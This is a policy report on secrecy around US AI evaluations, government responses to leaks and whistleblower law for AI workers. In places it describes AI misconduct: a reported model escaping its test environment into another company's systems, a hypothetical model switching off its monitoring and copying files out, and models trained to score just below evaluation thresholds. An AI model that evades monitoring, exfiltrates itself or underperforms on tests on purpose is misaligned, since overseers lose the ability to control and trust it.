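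On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the testing centre CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the story relied on unnamed sources and described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The centre could still test models and report the results within the government.

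In a letter on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. He supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that CAISI's reports also served American interests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and described security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, which helped businesses decide what to avoid.

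Officials justified the halt by arguing that some findings could expose sensitive information about frontier systems, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). This argument is strongest for the test questions. A developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and questions based on unrepaired software flaws would reveal those flaws to attackers. A spy could also use a detailed report to work out which model is most worth stealing. Security agencies add that an adversary can combine many harmless facts to learn something damaging, an idea known as the mosaic theory. Nestor notes that critics of the theory think officials also use it to hide embarrassing information, since it can justify withholding almost anything.

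The main objection is that outsiders can't check secret criteria. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good or see which organisations are shaping the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The testers may also lack capacity. The cyber agency CISA, which helps run the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff under the present administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). If the tests missed a dangerous ability, or officials applied the threshold more strictly to a company they disliked, outsiders would have little evidence of it.

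Security is a better reason for some of this secrecy than for the rest. Publishing the framework's procedures, such as how a company submits a model and how it can dispute a result, would do little to help an attacker. Britain has released, with few redactions, its 2008 list of technologies that may be subject to patent secrecy, while the American government blacked out nearly all of its 2009 equivalent. Security is an even weaker reason to suppress CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's open models, because anyone can download those models and test them.

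The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. Agencies may withhold classified information, restricted data and companies' trade secrets. These exemptions probably cover the benchmark and many test results. If the framework is not classified, an agency would need another ground for withholding it, and a judge could review that decision.

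## What could a White House do to punish or discredit a leak?

There is no public case yet of a White House suppressing a safety leak from an AI lab. But several presidents have gone after people who leaked about wars, surveillance or the president himself, so it is fairly clear what a president could do. The legal penalties are heaviest for officials and cleared contractors who disclose classified information. An AI researcher without a clearance who leaks only unclassified material is harder to punish by law, so a White House would rely more on attacking the researcher's credibility or pressuring the employer.

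### Finding the source

When classified information appears in the press, the agency it came from can report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The department asks whether the story is accurate, how many people had access to the information, and whether the agency would declassify it for a trial. If only a dozen people had access, the FBI starts with a short list of suspects.

Computer logs can shorten the list further. In 2017 The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained an NSA report on Russian hacking and gave the government a copy to check that it was genuine. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The NSA found that six people had printed it and one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the story came out, and a judge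 later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

Logs are less useful against someone who copies by hand. Nathan Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*, he copied secrets onto notebook paper and sometimes hid the notes in his socks and lunchbox. The FBI caught him because he was writing to an FBI agent he thought was a foreign official.

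An AI company keeps logs too, but the government needs the company's cooperation or a subpoena to get them. A company that also wants to find the leaker will probably cooperate.

Investigators can ask suspects to take a polygraph test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the tests were too inaccurate for screening staff at security agencies. Agencies still use them, partly because nervous people confess. In 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security tested employees to find leakers. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving employees polygraph tests, with exceptions for some theft investigations and certain security contractors.

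Officials can also investigate the employees who arrange polygraph tests. Nextgov's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026) reports that Homeland Security put seven employees of the cyber agency CISA on leave and investigated them after they arranged a counterintelligence polygraph that the agency's acting director failed. The department later cleared all seven.

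### Reporters' phones and accounts

A reporter's phone may immediately reveal a source. Rules adopted under President Biden barred federal prosecutors, with few exceptions, from seizing journalists' records or forcing them to name sources. Attorney General Pam Bondi revoked those rules in April 2025. In her memorandum, she condemned leaks that "undermine President Trump's policies", a much broader category than leaks of classified information. Prosecutors may now use subpoenas and search warrants against reporters, but they need high-level approval and must first make reasonable efforts to get the information elsewhere.

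Congress gave journalists firmer protection in the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally forbids officers to search for or seize their work materials. The main exception applies when officers have good reason to suspect the journalist of a crime, and in national-security cases that crime can be simply receiving the information.

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covers the federal workforce. They took a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a smartwatch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from ‘wholesale’ search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices* (2026). The government had arrested her alleged source, Pentagon contractor Aurelio Perez-Lugones, six days earlier, so the agents were looking for evidence against a known suspect. They reportedly told Natanson she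 was not a target. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026) calls this the Justice Department's first raid on a journalist's home in a national-security leak case.

Magistrate Judge William Porter, who had approved the warrant, later complained that the government had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act in its application. In February he decided to examine the devices himself instead of letting the Justice Department do it, and ordered the government to return everything outside the warrant, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*. In May Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that order and found that the Act barred the government from searching the protected materials. The *Post* had warned that the seizure put communications with more than 1,000 sources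 at risk, and for nearly four months those sources could not be sure whether the FBI would read their messages.

In July the Justice Department subpoenaed three *New York Times* reporters, two days after the paper reported security concerns about the president's new aircraft, a gift from Qatar. Stelter and Giraldo (2026) report in *Trump's DOJ says it will withdraw subpoenas targeting NY Times reporters* that FBI agents delivered some of the subpoenas to the reporters' homes and that some officials were asked to hand over their phones at the White House. Judge Arun Subramanian told prosecutors that subpoenas to journalists are "the last thing you do". The government withdrew the subpoenas on 23 July but said that its investigation was continuing. Straight Arrow's *DOJ drops subpoenas against 3 New York Times reporters* identifies the prosecutor who issued them as Jay Clayton, who now leads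 the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

Prosecutors can also demand a reporter's records from a technology company without telling the reporter. In another leak case, they obtained a court order for 18 months of journalists' LinkedIn metadata, which shows who contacted whom, and an order forbidding LinkedIn to tell the journalists. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that period, and fewer than 5% appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*. On 10 November a federal appeals court called the demand much too broad. But it refused to cancel the demand and told the lower court to narrow it, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*.

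Judges restrained the government in all three disputes, but this protected the reporters' other sources more than it did the suspected leaker. Perez-Lugones lost his job and his clearance, spent months in custody and is due to stand trial in February 2027.

### Prosecution under the Espionage Act

Prosecutors charged Perez-Lugones with five counts of passing on national defence information and one of keeping it, and he pleaded not guilty, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026). Both are offences under the Espionage Act of 1917, the main law against leaks. To convict a leaker, prosecutors must prove that the material relates to the national defence and that he wilfully gave it to someone not entitled to have it. If he passed on information in conversation rather than in a document, they must also prove he had reason to believe it could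 injure the United States or help another country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

Courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the government closely guarded the information and that its disclosure could do damage. The relevant section of the Act does not mention classification, but in practice prosecutors use a "secret" or "top secret" stamp as evidence of both.

The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, faced up to 115 years in prison on charges of espionage, theft and conspiracy. When his lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied the documents, the judge ruled the question irrelevant. The judge dismissed all the charges in May 1973 after learning that a team working for the White House had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist and that the government had illegally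 wiretapped Ellsberg.

There is a serious argument for such a strict law. A leaker usually sees only part of the picture and may misjudge what an adversary can learn from a document. A jury weighing the public benefit would need to see more secrets. Prosecutors say that Perez-Lugones disclosed current information about military movements in the Caribbean. If that is true, the disclosure could endanger troops. An AI leak could also do real harm if it included a working jailbreak, an unpatched software flaw or a description of how a lab guards its weights.

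Critics answer that the law treats someone who exposes illegal surveillance much like someone who sells secrets. The executive also decides whom to charge, and officials who leak in the president's favour rarely end up in court. But a charge can be true even when the president is hostile to the defendant. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, called his indictment political retribution, then admitted in June 2026 that he had illegally kept national security information. Career prosecutors had begun that investigation before Trump returned to office, as ABC News' *Here's a list of the individuals, including James Comey, targeted* (2026) reports.

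Thomas Drake's case shows how much an investigation can harm a leaker even when it mostly fails. Drake was a senior NSA official who believed the agency was wasting money on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer and had rejected a cheaper one with better privacy protections. He spoke to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter and said he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents raided his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences carrying up to 35 years in prison, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping documents.

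Just before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors withdrew some of their evidence to avoid revealing secret technology, and then dropped all ten charges. Drake pleaded guilty to misusing a government computer, a minor offence, and received a year's probation. The judge criticised the government for leaving him under suspicion for so long. Drake had by then lost his career and later worked in an Apple Store.

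### Dismissal and loss of clearance

An agency can punish a leaker without a trial. Most career civil servants can challenge a dismissal, but that right offers little protection if the job requires a security clearance and the agency revokes the clearance.

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required it. The Supreme Court ruled, five to three, that the board hearing his appeal could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check little more than whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. The Court thought predicting who might betray secrets was a judgement for the executive, unless Congress decided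 otherwise.

Lower courts have since mostly refused to question clearance decisions, though they disagree about whether someone can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a presidential memorandum revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. The judge objected that nobody had assessed Zaid individually, but he left agencies free to revoke the clearance later through the normal process. An administration that follows the usual procedure therefore still has great freedom to revoke clearances.

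### When the leaker works for an AI company

These penalties are much weaker against an engineer who tells a reporter about a failed safety test at a private lab. The president cannot fire her, and she may have no security clearance to revoke. The FBI cannot get a warrant to search her home without evidence of a federal crime.

An Espionage Act charge would be possible but difficult. The Act covers private citizens, and a prosecutor could argue that a model able to break into power grids relates to the national defence. But a company's test results are normally the company's secret, and the government would struggle to show that it had been guarding them. A criminal trade secrets charge would also be difficult, because prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer meant to benefit a foreign power or to let someone other than the owner profit from the secret. A person who wants to warn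 the public usually doesn't intend either.

Her employer is the more immediate threat. It can fire her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, unless a whistleblower law protects her.

The engineer's position would change if her lab took on classified work. Ellsberg was also a private employee, at RAND, but he had a clearance and the papers he leaked were classified. A researcher who leaked the NSA's classified assessment of a model could face the same charges as an NSA official. If the lab required a clearance for every research job, the executive could also end her career there by revoking hers, and after *Egan* a court would be unlikely to examine the reasons.

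### Discrediting the story

A White House that cannot punish a leaker may try to persuade the public that the story is false. Flat denial is easy and works as long as nobody can check the facts. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, adding, "not wittingly." Three months later journalists published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and Clapper had to admit that his answer had been wrong.

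A White House also can't easily deny a story while investigating the leak, because the investigation suggests that at least part of the story is true. Trump had given a harmless explanation for the Qatari aircraft's movements, but after the *Times* story about the plane, the Justice Department said it was pursuing people who had leaked classified information.

Because the president controls classification, he can also release the secrets that help him and withhold the rest. In July 2003 Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, wrote that the Bush administration had twisted intelligence to exaggerate the threat from Iraq. He had investigated a claim that Iraq was buying uranium in Niger and found it doubtful. The vice president's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, then gave a reporter passages from a secret intelligence assessment that supported the administration. Libby later testified that President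 Bush had authorised this. In the same assessment, State Department analysts dissented, calling the claims about African uranium highly dubious.

Selective release did not save the claim, and the White House conceded that it should not have been in the president's State of the Union address. Wilson had investigated the matter himself, so he could dispute the White House's account. But if a president published only the reassuring pages of the NSA's assessment of an AI model, outsiders might not know what the other pages contained.

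### Discrediting the person and pressing the employer

The men who broke into the psychiatrist's office in 1971 were looking for material to discredit Ellsberg, but they found nothing useful. In April 2025 the White House openly attacked two former officials. *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, a presidential memorandum, called one of them, Krebs, "a significant bad-faith actor". Krebs had not leaked anything. Trump had dismissed him as head of CISA for publicly saying that the 2020 election was secure.

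The memorandum revoked any clearance Krebs held and ordered a review of his conduct in government, including whether he had disclosed classified information. It also suspended clearances at his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, while officials reviewed them. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its staff had clearances. Krebs still resigned within a week, saying the decision was his own and that he wanted to fight the accusations. The company had little to lose directly from the suspensions, but it also had to consider what the government might do next.

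Trump signed a similar memorandum about Miles Taylor, who had written an anonymous newspaper article and a book about resistance to Trump inside his first administration. It suspended the clearances of Taylor's associates, including people at the University of Pennsylvania. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the book "full of falsehoods and fabricated stories" and also accused Taylor of disclosing sensitive information. A book can contain both, but insisting that Taylor made things up weakens the White House's complaint that he revealed secrets.

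*Since Trump's return to office, here's a list of those targeted* (Charalambous, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) listed both men as still under investigation in February 2026, and listed no charges against either. An open investigation can itself be a punishment, since its target needs a lawyer and may have trouble finding work.

An AI company would be more exposed to this kind of pressure than SentinelOne was, because the Commerce Department can restrict its foreign sales by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. Officials could tell the company that an employee was making cooperation difficult, without making an explicit threat. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a company into punishing someone else's speech. To use that ruling, the employee would need evidence of the threat, and an employer that had given in would have little reason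 to provide it.

The White House can also punish the outlet that runs the story. In September 2026 Trump barred more than 70 CNN, MS NOW and Politico journalists from the White House. NHPR's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026) reports that he first cited "two years of unfair and negative coverage", and that government lawyers mentioned national security only days later. On 13 October Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, blocked the ban while the case continues. KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now* (2026) reports that Kelly relied heavily on the president's public statements and that the government said it would appeal. A similar ban would be harder to challenge in court if the president kept his motives private.

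### What makes a claim hard to bury

Ellsberg's claims survived attacks on his character because they were supported by the roughly 7,000 pages of official history he had copied. When a court stopped the *New York Times* from printing the papers, other newspapers published them. On 29 June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a late-night subcommittee hearing, read from the papers and put thousands of pages into the record. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for this because the constitution protects what members of Congress do in a hearing.

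An official audit supported Drake. In 2004 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the NSA's approach might cost more, take longer and work less well than the alternative. The government released only a heavily censored version, and not until 2011, after Drake had spent more than three years under investigation or indictment. Krebs's claim was easier to check because it concerned an election, and recounts and court cases publicly supported it. Taylor's early accusations were easier to dismiss because readers had to trust an anonymous author.

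In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Trump attacked the complaint as second-hand and its author as partisan. But the White House's own record of the phone call confirmed the central point, and officials with first-hand knowledge testified before Congress. The complaint led to Trump's impeachment. The corroboration made the complaint harder to discredit but did much less to protect the witnesses, two of whom Trump removed from their posts two days after the Senate acquitted him.

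A safety leak from an AI lab may be harder to corroborate than these cases. Outside researchers can repeat a test on a public model, but not on one used only inside the lab. Officials could call a leaked memo about an internal model incomplete or forged, and the claim would then depend on a second insider or on the company confirming the document. If the lab lets only a small team see its test results, there is less likely to be a second insider, and anyone who did come forward would be easier to trace.

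## What protects an employee who reports a danger?

An insider who is worried about an AI project can tell a manager, a regulator, a member of Congress or an inspector general (who investigates misconduct inside a government agency) instead of a journalist. A whistleblower law may then forbid her employer from punishing her. Which law applies depends on who employs her, what she reports, whom she tells and whether the information is classified.

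Most laws for private-sector workers protect reports of illegal acts, but a dangerous AI project may not break any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. *The Future of AI Regulation* (Smulison) points out that workers in nuclear energy and aviation have clearer protection because Congress passed laws for those industries.

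### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. The company backed down after journalists reported the terms. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

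In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks they worried about "are not yet regulated" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI). The letter asked AI companies to give up agreements that ban criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

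Anonymous OpenAI employees separately complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, that the company's agreements silenced potential whistleblowers, according to the National Whistleblower Center. The Institute for Law & AI says the dispute over the exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed their own law.

### Private employees and California's SB 53

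California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, and neither do engineers on other teams who discover a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

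A covered employee may report a violation of the state's frontier AI law. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The employee doesn't have to prove that such an incident will happen, but she needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

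An employee may report the danger to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. The law does not mention journalists or specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

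If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and ask a judge for a quick injunction. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had legitimate reasons to do the same thing anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

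Employees whom SB 53 does not cover are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most other states have the same limit, with New York an exception. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue and required developers to publish safety plans. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, so the letter is weak evidence that it opposes whistleblower rights in particular.

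### Federal contractors

An AI company with a government contract is also subject to 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. The law also protects reports of gross waste, gross mismanagement of a federal contract and related lawbreaking. An employee may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement or Congress's audit office. She may also tell someone at her own company who handles misconduct.

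Section 4712 does not clearly require the danger to come from the government work. A safety researcher could therefore try to claim its protection after warning about her lab's commercial models, although a court might decide that Congress meant only dangers connected with the contract.

If the company punishes her, she can complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency's head can then order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. If the agency refuses or takes too long, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

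Section 4712 does not protect a contractor's employee whose report concerns an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the problem while working under a contract with such an agency. A similar statute for Pentagon contractors has the same exception. The NSA counts as an intelligence agency, so an employee who finds a danger while adapting a model for the agency has to use the intelligence channels described below.

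### Civil servants

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 gives most civil servants broader freedom to report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may even tell a reporter if the information is not classified and no statute specifically forbids its disclosure.

In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a television reporter that his agency was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save money on hotels, even though it had received warnings of a hijacking plot. The agency later fired him for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him, seven to two, because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had banned the disclosure. A tester at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could use the same argument if her managers had merely told her to keep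 an unclassified result quiet.

The rules differ for classified information, which a civil servant may take to an inspector general, an official the agency has designated, or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. The law also protects some disclosures of classified information to Congress, but not if an intelligence agency classified the information or if it reveals intelligence sources or methods.

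A civil servant who suffers retaliation normally complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and finally to a federal appeals court. The special counsel's own job is no longer secure from dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger in February 2025, and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued. Dellinger then dropped his lawsuit. The Act also excludes policy-making posts and lets the president exclude others if he decides that good administration requires it.

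People who report problems as part of their job can face a harder test for protection. A government employee whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models might have to prove that her agency meant to retaliate, not just that her report was a contributing factor in its action against her. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden have proposed a bill to restore the easier test, according to a Senate press release on Capitol Releases.

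### Intelligence employees

The 1989 Act does not cover the NSA, the CIA or the other main intelligence agencies. Their employees can use a procedure that Congress created in 1998 for reporting an "urgent concern". This can be a serious problem in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but not a disagreement about policy.

The employee gives her complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, the employee may contact the committees herself, but she must first give notice and follow instructions for doing so securely.

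The complaint about Trump's call to Ukraine's president tested this procedure in 2019. The inspector general found it credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire didn't pass it on within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. The committees received the complaint only on 25 September, after the inspector general had told them about it and the delay had become a public scandal. Justice Department lawyers could likewise argue that a safety problem at a private AI company is not an intelligence activity, even if the NSA discovered it.

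A separate law forbids retaliation against intelligence employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger through approved channels, whether or not the danger counts as an urgent concern. But the law leaves enforcement to the president. Inspectors general investigate and can recommend a remedy, the agency's head decides, and the employee generally cannot sue. Congress has also forbidden agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but the employee can appeal a revocation only within the executive branch.

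### The same memo from four workers

Suppose a lab in San Francisco uses a new model only internally. In 3 of 200 test runs, the model switched off its monitoring software and tried to copy files to an outside server. The lab's managers still plan to give the model wider access next week. Nobody has broken a law. A four-page memo describing the results reaches an engineer on the lab's safety team, a colleague who works on the lab's contract with the Energy Department, a tester at CAISI and an analyst at the NSA.

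| Worker | Who may receive the memo if it is unclassified | Who may receive it if it is classified | Who decides a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer | Her managers, a covered colleague who can investigate, the California attorney general or a federal authority | Only people authorised to see it, which normally excludes the state attorney general | A court |
| Contract employee | Responsible people at the lab, members of Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement | Only those recipients who are authorised to see it | The agency's head, then a federal court |
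| CAISI tester | Anyone, including a reporter, unless a statute forbids it | An inspector general, the special counsel, a designated official and, in some cases, Congress | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court |
| NSA analyst | Her superiors, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence, the intelligence committees | The same people, by secure means | The executive branch |

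The lab engineer would have trouble meeting the threshold in SB 53. Her lawyer would argue that the model was trying to evade its developer's control, which is on the law's list. The lab would answer that three failed attempts in a test fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Her colleague on the Energy Department contract would only have to argue that the danger was substantial and specific. The CAISI tester has the widest choice of where to report, but a company's test results may contain trade secrets, and a federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. The tester would be safer telling a reporter about the danger than handing over the whole memo.

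The government could classify the memo if the tests were part of secret government work. Any of the four who then gave it to a reporter would lose whistleblower protection and risk prosecution under the Espionage Act. Classification would hurt the engineer most, because she could no longer send the memo to the California attorney general, the only government recipient named in SB 53 who clearly does not answer to the president.

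A president who wanted the project to continue could dismiss many of the people who can lawfully receive the NSA analyst's memo, including the inspectors general, the special counsel and the director of national intelligence. Congress and the courts are outside his control, but her complaint may take weeks to reach Congress, and she cannot count on a court. Even a perfect whistleblower law would protect only her job, and none of these laws requires the person who receives the memo to stop the model.

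### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main U.S. federal proposal for private labs is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role in the company.

The bill would protect a worker who reports an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at the level of the most advanced systems. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The worker need only reasonably believe that she is reporting one of these. She could tell a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency,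 any member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The Labor secretary answers to the president too, but the 180-day limit would prevent him from blocking a case by doing nothing.

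If this bill became law, the San Francisco engineer could take her unclassified memo to any member of Congress without having to predict 50 deaths. The bill would help her much less with a classified memo. It protects only "lawful" acts and doesn't mention classified information, so it would not authorise her to show the memo to someone not entitled to see it.

The phrase about an appropriate response could also cause trouble. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) objects that the worker would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, while the company could cite any token measure as its response. This somewhat overstates the burden, because a reasonable belief would be enough on both points. But an engineer who went to Congress before her managers had had time to respond might be unprotected,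 so the analysis proposes deleting the phrase. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch worked on both this analysis and the Tech Policy Press article quoted above, so the two criticisms are not independent.

Their article supports the bill but identifies three gaps. One is that the bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who had already blown the whistle, but would not punish a company for imposing the agreement. An employee who doesn't know that her agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. The SEC has a rule against agreements that impede reports to it, and a 2024 case ended in an $18 million penalty.

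The bill would also not cover people whom the lab does not pay. If outside testers discover a danger, the lab can respond by closing their accounts. David Rein, who tested Anthropic's internal security, works for the nonprofit METR, so the bill would probably not stop a lab from cutting off access for someone in his position.

The third gap concerns shares, which make up much of the pay at many labs. Employees often cannot sell them unless the company arranges a sale. The bill does not specify whether taking away a whistleblower's shares, or excluding them from a sale, counts as retaliation. Its ban on discrimination "in any other manner" is broad enough to support the employee's case, but after what happened to Kokotajlo, it would be sensible for the bill to address this explicitly. Gitau and colleagues add that the bill should expressly forbid threats to an employee's visa, which would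 matter to the many foreign researchers at American labs.

Senator Grassley and his co-sponsors do not appear to have answered these criticisms in public. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, argues more generally that restrictive agreements discourage AI workers from approaching the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* podcast that he saw no real downside to the bill and that, at most, "it doesn't go far enough". Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* finds that the bill respects this interest and covers more workers and more kinds of report than California's law. The bill helps protect those secrets by covering reports to officials and managers but not to the press. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public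 disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which would help whistleblowers more but put more company secrets at risk.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that skips the usual debate and recorded vote, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, and KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that several other bills failed that way in the Senate's last week before the election campaign. Grassley's bill was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

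In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. Whistleblower protections also appeared in the Great American AI Act, a House draft that was later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote one of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, said in September that they could be recombined for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the states' frontier safety legislation with federal rules and bar states from imposing their own on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But according to a November summary from its co-author Lori Trahan, more protective state laws would stand. It is therefore uncertain how much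 of SB 53 would survive, including its protection for employees who report a breach of its safety rules.

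## Could Congress stop a project the president wants to continue?

A member or committee of Congress that receives a warning about an AI model cannot order anyone to switch it off. Congress as a whole can forbid almost any commercial activity by passing a law, but the president can veto the bill. Congress can also use its control over government spending and its power to investigate.

### Why a simple vote is not enough

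In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that the House of Representatives had acted unconstitutionally when it cancelled an immigration decision on its own. If Congress wants to change the legal rights of people outside Congress, both chambers must pass the same measure and present it to the president, who can sign or veto it. The case concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya who stayed in the United States after his visa ran out. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law then allowed either chamber to cancel such decisions, and the House cancelled his in December 1975. Justice Byron White objected in his dissent that nearly 200 other statutory provisions gave Congress a similar power.

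Congress therefore can't pass a law that lets labs train ever larger models until the House votes to stop them. It could instead forbid training above a certain size until a later law permits it. A president who wanted a project to continue would then need Congress to pass that law. But the original ban would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

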